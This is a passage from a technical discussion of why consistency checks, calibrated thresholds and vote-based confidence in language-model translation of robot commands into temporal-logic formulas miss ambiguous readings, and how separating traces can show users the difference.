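A model can give the same answer ten times and still miss another reading. Suppose half of all users mean separate visits by "eventually visit A and B", half mean both regions at once, and the model always writes (F A) ∧ (F B). Every symbol appears in 100% of the answers, so the tool never prompts the user to clarify, and the formula is wrong for half of the users. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the other reading never appears among the answers.

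Calibration could expose the problem if the calibration commands included both readings, because the correct symbol would then sometimes have a share of zero. At a target of 95%, if this happened in about one command in twenty, the threshold would fall to zero and the list should in theory contain every possible symbol. However, the procedure that Sundarsingh and colleagues published lists only symbols that the model has produced, so the other reading would still be missing. If one person labels all the calibration commands and tends to choose the same reading as the model, the threshold won't reveal the problem either.

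Disagreement is also an unreliable sign. The formulas (F A) ∧ (F B) and (F B) ∧ (F A) are equivalent, but if a model alternates between them, its output will suggest uncertainty about whether A or B comes next. The user may then get a question whose answer doesn't change the formula's meaning.

The confidence scores in nl2spec are votes over its three runs, and they are no better at revealing ambiguity. Cosler and colleagues also used a low temperature, which makes a model more likely to repeat its most probable answer. They don't say whether the votes were more divided on the ambiguous sentences, of which there were at least nine.

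A tool can look for a second reading by asking a model for every reading or by keeping several parses of the sentence. Aruta and colleagues found that models asked for every reading often return only one. Fushimi and colleagues keep several parses, and suggest planning a path for each formula and letting the user compare them. But two formulas can lead to the same path. If A and B overlap nearby, a planner may send the robot to the overlap under both F(A ∧ B) and (F A) ∧ (F B), and the user will see no difference. A separating trace avoids this by showing the robot visiting A, leaving, and then visiting B, which satisfies only (F A) ∧ (F B).
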